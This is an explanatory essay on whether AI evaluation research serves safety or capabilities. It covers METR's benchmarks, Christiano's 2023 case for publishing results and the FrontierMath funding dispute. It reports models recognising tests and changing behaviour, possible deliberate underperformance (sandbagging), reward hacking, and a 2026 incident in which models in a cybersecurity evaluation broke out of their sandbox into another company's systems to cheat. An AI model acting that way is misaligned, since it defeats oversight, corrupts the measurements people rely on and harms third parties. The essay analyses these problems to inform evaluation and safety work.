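# Does Research on AI Evaluation Methods Advance Safety More Than Capabilities?

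## What evaluation research is and how it can serve both safety and capabilities

An evaluation of an AI system is the process of measuring what the system can do or how it behaves. It includes the tasks, the conditions under which the system attempts them, the grading, and the interpretation of the result. Companies that develop AI run evaluations to see what to improve and what they can release. Governments and independent researchers run them too, often to find out whether a system could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Evaluation methodology research is work on how to design tasks, grade answers, handle the statistics, and check what conclusions a score supports.

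Philanthropists who want to reduce the risks of AI fund some of this research, but people who share that aim disagree about whether it helps. A regulator can learn from a good test that a model has become dangerous, and the model's developer can learn from the same test what to work on next. The first use serves safety, meaning the prevention of harm from AI, and the second serves capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do.

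### A test of bug fixing

To test whether an AI model can fix software bugs, researchers can collect bugs that programmers have already reported and repaired, give the model the code as it stood before each repair, and ask for a fix. A grader then checks the result. Here the grader is a program that runs automated tests on the changed code and records a pass or a fail, but it can also be a person or another AI model. The bugs and the scoring rule together form a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. One well-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 such tasks from real open-source projects. David Rein, a researcher at the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), discusses it in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. He calls it perhaps the best popular example of a realistic benchmark, because success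 or failure on a real task is easy to interpret.

An evaluation involves more than its benchmark. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, recorded in 2024, METR founder Beth Barnes said that a benchmark is usually just a data set, whereas METR tries to write a protocol. The protocol starts from a specific story of how AI could cause a catastrophe and covers how to run the test and how to notice that a measurement has gone wrong.

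Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. For example, a model that passes 60% of the tasks in a bug-fixing benchmark may not be able to fix 60% of the bugs in real projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined a similar question (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code). Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 fixes by AI models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only about 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader, and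 roughly half of the fixes that passed the automated tests would not have been accepted into the project. Some of the rejected fixes were just badly written, while others broke something else or did not solve the problem.

The models in that study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the figure may not hold for newer ones. METR also declined to conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable fixes. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments and revise, and METR thought better prompting would probably remove many of the faults. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools or further training. Poor elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. Barnes mentions that a model can seem much less intelligent just because the tester used the wrong text format. Too much help can make a model look more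 capable than it is, since the tester may end up supplying the skill. To address this, she suggests tuning the prompts and tools on one set of tasks and measuring performance on another.

Elicitation is also where evaluation research most clearly overlaps with capabilities research. A prompt or tool that lets a model fix more bugs in a test will often let it fix more bugs for customers.

Weak methods are common in AI evaluation, so there is plenty of room for improvement, whether that benefits safety or capabilities. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score on a test with low validity may be irrelevant or misleading. Only 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI testing.

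### Two routes from a test to the world

One way evaluation research can serve safety is by informing decisions about whether to release a system, restrict who may use it, protect it from theft, or regulate it. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to a passage of the International AI Safety Report that The Machine Herald (2026) quotes. Some developers and governments set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which they require extra precautions. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, often rely on test results as well.

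Even a bug-fixing test can matter for safety, because software skill contributes to AI research. Rein told AXRP that METR worries most about AI systems that do much of that research, because progress could then outrun the methods people use to check and supervise the systems. For more direct dangers, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes a stricter standard. It recommends measuring how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, compared with the tools the actor already has.

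This route works only if the result is trustworthy and somebody acts on it, and either condition can fail. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. On the second condition, Michael Dickens observed in Charlie Guthmann's forum discussion *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had found that their latest models might cross thresholds for dangerous capabilities and had released them anyway. That is compatible with the report's account of extra safeguards, since the tests may have affected how the companies released the models more than whether they did.

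The other route runs through development, and it has several branches. A test can direct research. Developers often improve a system by hill-climbing: they try a change, keep it if the score on a chosen measure rises, and repeat. METR's study of maintainers would serve this purpose rather well. It cautions forecasters against reading too much into a score, and it also contains the finding that OpenAI's GPT-5 was substantially weaker at code quality than Anthropic's models, which is just what an engineer at OpenAI would want to know. (There is no evidence that anyone there used it.)

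A test can also attract investment. The essay *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), by a contributor to METR's task collection, cites two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia whose case for betting on AI agents centered on a METR graph. A test can become training material too. A set of tasks with an automatic grader is most of what a developer needs for a reinforcement learning environment, a simulated setting in which developers use the scores to update the model. Bug fixing suits this because a program can grade thousands of attempts without human help.

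Training on a flawed grader can teach a model reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task's designers wanted. Models sometimes do this in tests too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

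A test that is good enough for one route may be useless for the other. In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo compares a benchmark that guides builders to a compass, and one that justifies trust in a finished system to a certificate. The compass only has to point in the right direction. Koyejo's best evidence comes from image recognition. When researchers built a new version of the ImageNet test in 2019, accuracy fell by eleven to fourteen percentage points, but the models' ranking stayed almost the same. A developer could therefore have relied on the old test to choose between two designs, but a regulator could not have relied on it to know how often a system makes mistakes.

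Regulators need more precise measures than developers do, which gives some reason, though not a strong one, to expect methodology research to favour safety. Koyejo adds that training aimed at a benchmark, or reward hacking, can distort models' rankings as well as their scores. A researcher who repairs such a test therefore also repairs the rankings that developers use to guide their work.

### Differential progress

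The usual framework for weighing these effects is differential progress, which means advancing protective work faster relative to the work that creates the risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an early version, called "differential technological development", in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but that people can influence how fast various technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore argued that they should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce the danger, so that vaccines and sensors, for example, arrive before biological weapons.

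Bostrom counted a development that helps offence and defence equally as neutral for security, unless it came from countries one has reason to trust. By that standard, an evaluation that helped developers and regulators equally would not count as a safety advance, however good the science. The principle does not settle which technologies to speed up and which to delay. In the same paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth having early because it could help with other dangers. Many people who cite the principle today use it to argue against developing superintelligence early.

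Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed the idea into a proposal for governments, companies and philanthropic funders. They distinguish risk-increasing technologies from three kinds that can reduce risk. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does at a fossil-fuel power plant, an example Anders Sandberg gives in *Differential Technology Development*. Defensive technologies protect against its effects, and substitutes replace it. The approach requires that people can foresee what a technology will do and can change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible.

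Their categories are about technologies, and an evaluation is closer to a method. In a post about the paper, Sandbrink and colleagues saw merit in defining technology broadly enough to include methods and the design of institutions, which would cover evaluation. Evaluation still fits awkwardly, because a bug-fixing test gives people information but does not itself make a model safer. Whether the information reduces risk depends on who acts on it and how. This makes the foresight requirement unusually hard to meet, since a funder has to predict how readers will behave as well as how good the research will be.

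### Three questions and a baseline

People debating evaluation research often conflate three questions that can have different answers. Let *S* be the reduction in risk from better decisions, *C* the increase in risk from faster capabilities progress, and *A* the net reduction in risk from the best other use of the same money.

1. Does the work speed up capabilities at all? If it does, and if faster progress is harmful, *C* is greater than zero.
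2. Is the work good on balance? It is if *S* − *C* is greater than zero.
3. Does it help safety more than other spending would? It does if *S* − *C* is greater than *A*.

For example, a hypothetical grant with *S* = 10 and *C* = 3 speeds up capabilities but is still good on balance. If *A* = 12, it is the wrong grant anyway. Showing that developers use a benchmark answers only the first question, and the third remains open even if regulators use it. One participant in the forum thread *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea...* answers the three questions separately, saying that more benchmarks are extremely unlikely to make a significant difference to capabilities, that they are good overall, and that building them is probably not the most effective safety work a person could do.

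*S*, *C* and *A* are counterfactual effects, meaning differences between what happens with the work and what would have happened without it. This matters because developers also build private tests. Suppose a nonprofit publishes a bug-fixing benchmark in January, and a developer would have finished an equally good private one in April. The developer gains three months' use of a test. If the developer already had a better test, it gains nothing, however often its engineers run the public one.

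The quality of the private tests therefore matters, and outsiders know little about it. Another participant in the same thread suggests that the leading companies have all kinds of internal benchmarks and need no outside help, so a public benchmark mostly informs everyone else. But in 2024 Barnes told AXRP that she had not seen much evidence of really good benchmarks hidden inside the companies, and she described making data sets as tedious work that most people do not want to do. If she was right, outside researchers were supplying something that developers lacked.

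Public tests also have two effects that private tests would not. Public scores let outsiders compare companies, which helps regulators, and they give companies a visible contest to win. Nick Laing, in Guthmann's discussion, lists that contest among the ways benchmarks could speed up development.

The same discount applies to the safety benefit. Dickens guesses that politicians care more about obvious abilities, such as writing good code, than about benchmark scores. If a legislator would have supported the same law after using the product for an afternoon, the benchmark contributed little to that support.

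### The main positions

Supporters of public measurement argue that developers already know roughly what their systems can do but governments and the public do not, so publishing results mostly helps the people who might impose limits. Those people also need some measure to base the limits on. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made an influential argument of this kind in 2023.

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* argues that investors and AI companies now get more use out of the results of general capability tests than the public does, so producing those results probably raises risk. The essay exempts tests that imply a recommendation, such as tests of how well people can monitor a model.

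Others divide the field by subject. The person who started the thread on capabilities benchmarks as safety work readily accepts tests for knowledge of biological weapons, where a company that uses the test to improve its product serves the common interest. The same person sees a much weaker case for tests of skill at software or AI research.

Some people doubt that any evaluation results influence those in charge. Dickens thinks that when a result is worrying, safety researchers raise concerns but those with actual power carry on as before. He considers faster AI development by far the biggest downside of benchmarking.

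## The 2023 argument for publishing what AI systems can do

In July 2023 the staff of ARC Evals, later renamed METR, were working out how much to publish about the models they tested. Christiano, who had helped start the project, was urging them to publish more, and at their request he wrote a post explaining why, speaking only for himself. He expected disagreement, especially within effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, and he did not think the post made a complete or convincing case. He mainly wanted to state the view clearly enough for people to discuss it.

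He favored publishing test tasks, results for particular systems, and frank discussion of what the systems did well and badly. He would even have published small design improvements when they were hard to separate from the results. He was mainly interested in language-model agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly to plan and carry out a task. A well-known example was AutoGPT, which hobbyists were trying out that year.

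On 1 August, ARC Evals released *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a report on whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges. Christiano, a co-author, thought the team should eventually share much more, including transcripts and the details of the agents. One reader worried instead that companies would compete for the best score, and suggested publishing only the top result on each task without naming the model. A team member replied that the report gave the number of agents that completed each task, which made models similarly hard to compare.

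### Better information and better precautions

Christiano's starting point is that people who underestimate AI systems take too few precautions. How carefully a company should guard a model from thieves depends on what a thief could do with it, so a company that underrates its model will probably underspend on security. Even a cautious company can underrate its model, for example by assuming that it cannot tell a test from real use. Christiano expected that, barring a major accident, evidence of dangerous capabilities would be one of the main things that moved governments to act. He thought most of the risk over the next few years came from the chance that AI would take humanity by surprise. Barnes described METR's mission to AXRP in nearly the same way. Christiano guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

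This argument assumes that the information is accurate, but a test can make a model look less capable than it is. Barnes gave an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast after OpenAI had released o1, a model that reasons at length, out of users' sight, before it answers. She said such a model could recognise a METR test it had read about on the internet and deliberately do a mediocre job. She did not think this was very likely, but it bothered her that the test would give the same score whether the model was weak or was strong and hiding it.

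Accurate results can reassure people too. A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that people who hear that a model cannot yet cause a particular catastrophe will relax, and will later wish that someone had pushed them to take AI seriously. Christiano was thinking mostly of people who underestimate AI. But someone who supports strict rules because they overestimate today's models might support weaker rules after reading accurate measurements. Christiano also appeals to a general presumption among scientists that accurate information reduces risk. That seems right to me as a default, but it does not show whether underestimating or overestimating AI is more common.

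### Why the extra speed might cost little

Christiano names two ways published results speed up AI. People who learn that models are better than they thought may invest more, and researchers who learn where models fail may choose better problems. He gives several reasons to think both effects are small compared with the benefit.

People who build language models already have a good feel for what the models can do, so a written report mostly teaches people outside the field. In his view, the people most excited about AI in 2023 were already pushing so hard that they were running short of computing hardware and trained scientists, so each new enthusiast would add less than the one before. He thought policy worked differently, because governments and companies respond to clear evidence and broad agreement.

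He also doubted that detailed knowledge of the models' weaknesses had contributed much to recent progress, which he attributed mostly to larger and more efficient models. He thought people would have found the main ideas anyway. His example was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step before answering. Several people came up with it independently within two months of GPT-3's release.

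At least one evaluation may have sped up AI development. A forum participant recalled that the creators of AutoGPT may have been inspired by ARC Evals' tests, which they had read about in OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-4. The same participant guessed that this made no more than a few weeks' difference, since many others were building similar programs. Another noted that METR later put a lot of effort into improving its own agents and beat many commercial ones on its tests, but gained little compared with waiting six months for better models. These are recollections, not studies, but both fit Christiano's view that small improvements in agent design do little harm.

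His overall estimate, which he called a wild guess, was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. In the terms used earlier, if *S* is 20 then *C* is between 2 and 4. Two moderate errors would eliminate that margin. If he overstated the benefits and understated the harm by a factor of three each, the ratio would fall to between 0.6 and 1.1, and publishing would do about as much harm as good.

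### Time lost now and regained later

Christiano argues that publishing would do little harm, partly because some of the time lost to faster progress would be regained later. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models and perhaps only millions on agents. That would leave an overhang, his term for a stock of cheap improvements that nobody had made yet. Once agents became profitable, companies would invest much more and make those improvements quickly. If people made some of them earlier, fewer would remain to speed up progress then.

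He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it down by half a day later. He also guessed that a day of preparation is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because many more people will be working on the risks and they will be able to study systems closer to the dangerous ones. Measured in days at their 2023 value, the net effect is

−1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.

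More generally, if *r* is the number of days returned and *v* is the value of a later day relative to a present one, the net effect is −1 + *rv*. Christiano was sympathetic to estimates of *r* from 0 to 0.9, and thought *v* might often be much higher than 2.

| Days returned (*r*) | Later day worth the same (*v* = 1) | Worth twice as much (*v* = 2) | Worth four times as much (*v* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
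| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

The result depends on later time being worth more. If all days are worth the same, acceleration does harm everywhere in Christiano's range. If later days are worth twice as much, acceleration helps only if more than half of each day lost is regained later, and he could only guess at that fraction.

His explanation of *r* also ties the argument to 2023. He points out that *r* must average zero across all kinds of progress, since speeding everything up by a day brings everything forward by a day. Neglected areas have a higher *r* because they can grow more later, while areas that already attract heavy investment tend to have a negative *r*. Agents no longer look neglected, as the Sequoia partners' enthusiasm for them in January 2026 shows. If *r* has fallen to 0.1 and later days are still worth double, the net effect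 of a day's acceleration is −0.8.

One reader also argued that early work on agents builds skill at making them, which companies can use as soon as stronger models arrive. Christiano had heard similar claims about momentum and thought the previous ten years of AI were evidence against them. Another reader noted that the calculation assumes there will be a later period in which to use the returned time. If the next big jump in capabilities were catastrophic, no time would be returned.

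Christiano thought that speeding up AI further in 2023 was harmful on balance, though less harmful than many people feared, and he strongly discouraged work on better agents as a safety strategy. His case for publishing required only that the net effect be small compared with the value of the information.

### What kind of agents developers would build

Another reason he did not much mind if publishing led to better agents was that he considered them an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. An agent like AutoGPT breaks its goal into steps that a person can read, and the underlying model proposes steps that a person would approve of. A better-designed agent can reach the same level of ability with a smaller model, which he thought was less likely to deceive its developers. Developers also did not have to give the agent a measurable goal of the kind that invites reward hacking. He thought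 agents could become as useful as humans before serious reward hacking appeared.

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this debate takes place, disagreed. He said AutoGPT did not work, and that he knew of hardly any task where splitting the work among sub-processes beat a good prompt. He expected developers to train agents end to end in complicated environments, rewarding success and leaving the model to do more of its planning internally. He thought this was among the worst ways the field could develop if the goal was to keep AI under control.

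Christiano replied that end-to-end training would probably make only a marginal difference to performance, and offered to bet that written reasoning and tool use would matter more and more. Another participant brought up Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code, whose designers had tested its components and found that they mattered. Habryka called it a good example, but guessed that OpenAI would mostly use reinforcement learning to solve the same problem.

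Christiano and Habryka each got something right. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that models do much better when they can reason and use tools, as Christiano had predicted. She thought it a good sign that developers were moving towards agents whose reasoning people can follow. But developers were also relying on reinforcement learning, as Habryka had predicted. Barnes explained that rewarding only the right answer puts pressure on the model to drift away from ordinary English. She had already noticed strange shorthand and ungrammatical half-sentences in about ten examples of o1's reasoning that OpenAI had published.

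Christiano's expectation about reward hacking has held up less well, as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models shows. Agents were arguably very useful by then, so the order of events may have been roughly what he expected, but his reason for expecting that order turned out to be wrong. Developers now train agents on large collections of tasks with automatic graders, and a grader's score is the kind of measurable goal he thought agents could do without.

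Habryka still guessed in 2023 that sharing information about capabilities was good overall. Christiano agreed with another reader that the two parts of the argument are independent, so someone who dislikes better agents can still support publishing because governments and developers need the information.

### Capability benchmarks as safety work

Christiano said little about who would use the information, or for what. Charlie Steiner, who started the forum thread on capability benchmarks as safety work, pressed this question. Steiner could see how a benchmark of machine-learning research would show someone building an AI to do that research where to improve it. It was less clear to Steiner how a legislator would use the benchmark, or a SWAT team deciding when to raid a data centre.

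The most developed answer was about policy triggers. A law that restricts AI above some level of ability needs a way to define that level. Many policymakers doubt that AI will be a big deal but would want much more regulation if they changed their minds, so they might accept a law today that takes effect only if future models reach a certain test result. Tests would also let people who predict rapid progress build a track record.

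One participant suggested asking politicians and their staff which hypothetical result would change their minds. Another doubted that they could predict this, and a third thought they would change their minds "when it starts automating everything in the real world". If the third participant is right, politicians would be persuaded too late, so agreeing on a trigger in advance is more useful than publishing a result in the hope of persuading them.

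Others who replied had a different audience in mind. One participant knew many people in the technology industry who dismissed AI as a useless fad, and thought benchmarks might get them to take it seriously. But the same participant saw that doubters convinced by a benchmark may respond by funding AI companies. This is the first of Christiano's two acceleration effects, and it is hard to see how anyone could publish evidence that worries legislators without also attracting investors.

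Several participants relied on the claim that developers already have enough benchmarks, but Barnes's account of developers' internal tests puts that in doubt. Another recalled one benchmark being defended on narrower grounds. It covered too little of its subject to be much use for training, but it could still show how capable a model was. That defence works only while the benchmark is narrow, and a regulator learns less about the rest of the subject from a narrow benchmark.

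### Whether evaluators end up serving the companies

Some critics think the main harm of evaluation has little to do with speed. Connor Leahy, the founder of the AI company Conjecture, discussed governance in *Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race*, an interview on the podcast The Trajectory. According to a participant in Steiner's thread, Leahy has argued on that podcast that AI companies use the scientists who make evaluations to create confusion and delay a conclusion, much as cigarette companies used cancer researchers. Another participant objected that the evidence on smoking was far stronger than the evidence on AI risk has ever been.

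*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes a more detailed case, arguing that evaluations are useful only if a law stops companies from deploying dangerous systems, and that evaluators have drawn money and attention away from passing such a law. The author knows of no case in which an outside evaluation forced a company to block or delay a model. The extra safeguards of 2025 are not a counterexample, since the companies chose to add them. Evaluators look for evidence that a system is dangerous, but the author thinks the burden of proof should be on companies to show that their research will not cause human extinction.

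The author's third complaint is that evaluators depend on the companies, which decide whether and when evaluators get access to a model, and under what confidentiality terms. The essay quotes METR's chief executive as saying that its early work was not meaningful oversight, partly because nondisclosure agreements left METR without formal authority to alert anyone. This is a serious problem for Christiano's argument, because an evaluator who needs a company's permission may be unable to publish the most worrying results, even though publishing those would do the most good.

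Several readers thought the essay overstated its case. One pointed out that relevant laws exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and said evaluators' work had helped get such laws passed. Another described a chicken-and-egg problem in which legislators find it hard to pass a rule when nobody has worked out how to carry it out. A reader also compared the burden of proof in AI with that in medicine. The United States did not require drug makers to prove both safety and efficacy until 1962, after a public outcry and decades of weaker regulation. The analogy suggests that evaluators are laying the groundwork for a stricter system, but also that the strict rules came only after a disaster.

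Christiano's estimate of 5 to 10 leaves out these harms, because he compared the benefits only with the harm from faster progress. If evaluation helps companies deflect criticism, or replaces campaigning for a law, publishing could do more harm than good even if it never sped up progress.

### What has moved governments

In early 2025, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, made a related criticism of EnigmaEval, a set of long reasoning problems on which AI models scored below 10% even in the easier part. She saw no safety benefit in it. She said people had once hoped that results like these would shock lawmakers into action, but that no scientific result would replace advocacy, and that findings needed to come with recommendations, policies and enforcement. Jim Babcock replied that evaluations also help experts understand the situation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who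 relayed the exchange, was becoming sceptical as well, because he thought such benchmarks did not convince policymakers at all.

Later events give some support to Christiano's premise about governments. Mowshowitz's later newsletter *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* describes how the Trump administration reluctantly accepted that it needed a role in supervising the release of the most advanced models, after Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 raised alarm about cybersecurity. The models' dangerous capabilities changed the administration's position, but it is less clear that published evaluations did, since people could see for themselves that the models were good at finding security flaws. Christiano had expected dangerous capabilities to become more obvious over time, which would leave less for measurement to add.

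Developers have also reacted to capabilities. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the large gains in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fuelled a debate inside the company about how far and how fast the race could safely go. The staff did not need an outside evaluator to learn what their model could do. In the same week, OpenAI's leaders were talking openly about the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

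Outsiders still know less than developers about what AI can do, but the gap has changed. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* argues that so many people now use advanced AI that anyone interested in a capability graph already has a fairly good idea of what AI can do, though that idea is often six months out of date. Barnes worries more about models that companies use internally and have not released. Tests of released models cannot fully show what these internal models can do. She told 80,000 Hours that testing before release could even do harm if it delayed the release, because the public would then learn too late that a model was alarming and that the company should not build a stronger one.

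The premise that has weakened most is that detailed knowledge of weaknesses does little for progress. A list of tasks that agents failed was of limited use to developers when most progress came from larger models, but now they can put a published task and its grader straight into a training environment. Christiano wanted evaluators to share both tasks and results, but the case for sharing results is now much stronger than the case for sharing tasks. A regulator can learn that agents completed eight tasks out of twelve without seeing any of them, while a developer would gain far more from the tasks than from the number. One forum participant considers capability evaluations harmful by default unless, at a minimum, developers never get direct access to the test. However, if a test is kept secret, outsiders cannot check whether it is valid.

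## FrontierMath, a nonprofit's benchmark owned by a developer

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading, built it because the best models were close to mastering the older mathematics tests. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to the problems, which Epoch kept secret from the public and other AI developers. Epoch said it aimed to help researchers and the public understand what AI can do. It did not present FrontierMath as a safety project, though some people who worked on it cared about safety.

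More than 60 mathematicians wrote the original problems. Each has an answer that a program can check, often a whole number or a formula, and models may run code while they work. Because the problems were unpublished, the answers could not have been in models' training data, as can happen with public tests like SWE-bench Verified. About a quarter of the FrontierMath problems were at the level of a mathematics olympiad, half were harder, and another quarter could take an expert weeks. When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2% of the problems.

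### The commission and the disclosure

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems. The November announcement did not mention this. On 20 December OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and said the model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support the same day, but did not explain who owned the problems or could see them. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained in a forum post that mathematicians writing the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

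Epoch set out the terms later that month in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owned all 300 problems and had the statements and solutions for all but 50. Those 50 were a holdout set, which testers keep back to check whether a model does equally well on material its developer has not seen. OpenAI would get the statements of these 50 problems but not the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else.

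OpenAI had also agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally, according to a comment by Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, quoted in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025). One of the contributing mathematicians said even a written promise would not be very reassuring, since it was unclear how anyone could check that OpenAI had kept it.

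Besiroglu wrote about the holdout set as though it already existed, but Epoch was still making it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score for o3 but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout.

Epoch also gave two accounts of what it could tell contributors. In his first comments, Besiroglu said the contract specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. He said Epoch had told some of the mathematicians, though not systematically, that an AI company was paying. In its later statement, Epoch said the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company sponsored the work, but that it needed permission before disclosing OpenAI's involvement publicly.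 The two accounts are compatible if the contract barred Epoch only from revealing OpenAI's identity. But Epoch did not say whether it could have told contributors that the sponsor would see their solutions, which some of them would have cared about more than the money.

### Gaining from a test without training on it

If a developer trains a model on a test's solutions, the model may memorise them, which makes its score worthless. OpenAI had good reason to avoid this, and even critics of the arrangement thought it unlikely. They worried more about model selection, a form of hill-climbing in which a developer uses the test to choose between training methods, versions of a model saved at different points in training, or ways of prompting it. The test problems never enter the training data, but the finished model is better because the developer discarded the worse options.

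One reader of *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a forum post from the time, saw no problem with a private benchmark that Epoch ran only on new releases, but thought OpenAI could build better systems faster if it could run the benchmark whenever it liked. Some developers train a process reward model, which grades individual steps of another model's reasoning and can steer it towards a solution. The post describes how a developer could use FrontierMath to find which of several such graders works best. It says a promise not to train on the problems would not rule this out, but does not allege that OpenAI did it.

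How much a developer gains depends on how hard the test is for its models. Suppose a new training method lets a model solve a quarter more problems. If the model used to solve 2% of 300 problems, it goes from six to seven or eight, which could easily be luck. If it used to solve 40%, it goes from 120 to 150, which is unlikely to be luck. FrontierMath was therefore too hard in November 2024 to help much in choosing between designs, especially with the small models that researchers use to try out ideas with little compute. As models improved, it became more useful to OpenAI, which still had its copy.

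Nat McAleese of OpenAI said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. McAleese said OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had settled the training data, and looked at o3's results only after picking the version it would announce. The dates make this plausible, since one forum participant thought work on the problems had begun only around September 2024. But outsiders could not check the statement, and it covers only those two models. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI used the problems to choose between later models.

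### What the held-out problems can detect

By 2026 Epoch had added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that OpenAI also commissioned, and had published a few problems from both Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 as examples. OpenAI had the statements of all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. It also had the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in Tier 4, and Epoch withheld both for the other 20.

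Epoch compared how OpenAI's models did on the two groups. The GPT-5.2 Pro results come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and part of the test | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

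On Tier 4, the models did better on problems OpenAI had never seen, probably because those happened to be easier. Epoch found no evidence of overfitting, where a model does well on particular test problems but is not equally good at similar ones. On Tiers 1–3, the models did better on the problems OpenAI had seen, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 53 problems were held back, so the gap would have to be about 15 percentage points to be unlikely to arise by chance, and this comparison could miss moderate overfitting.

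The holdout set could not detect model selection. A developer that picks the better of two training methods gets a model that is better at mathematics in general, so its scores rise on both the holdout problems and the rest. A holdout set protects the validity of a score but does not stop the test from speeding up progress.

### What OpenAI gained and what the public learned

OpenAI could probably have bought something similar elsewhere. One commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* doubted that hiring mathematicians directly would have taken OpenAI much longer. Another forum reader used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which OpenAI could easily afford.

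OpenAI may have found it harder to recruit mathematicians directly, because some who wrote problems for a nonprofit might have refused to write them for OpenAI, or charged more. One contributor had guessed from the start that there was an industry sponsor, probably OpenAI, and had judged the project worse for safety relative to capabilities than their other research. This person drafted a withdrawal email but never sent it, and later thought staying had been the right decision, though it was unclear whether the project's impact was good or bad. Contributors who had not guessed could not consider the sponsor when deciding whether to take part.

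Anthropic's results suggest that OpenAI gained little from its access to the problems. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4. By June its Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, against about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Anthropic did not have the solutions, so it must have made most of that progress with other data and other tests. It could have seen the problem statements, because Epoch has to send them to a model to test it. For data security, Epoch ran one model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek on another company's servers. Access may still have helped OpenAI improve somewhat sooner, but the comparison makes a large effect seem unlikely.

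The public got scores that did not come from the developers, and these were informative almost immediately. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that when Epoch tested OpenAI's released models in 2025, the best, o4-mini, solved 15% to 19% of the problems and o3 came third. These results were well short of the 25% OpenAI had announced. Epoch, which had not been involved in OpenAI's tests, suggested in its notes on *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that OpenAI might have used better tools or more computing power, and pointed out that OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180 problems. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* described o3-mini as less capable in an ordinary chat window than the headline figure had suggested, and also gave elicitation as a possible part of the reason. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's figure would have overestimated what the product could do for them.

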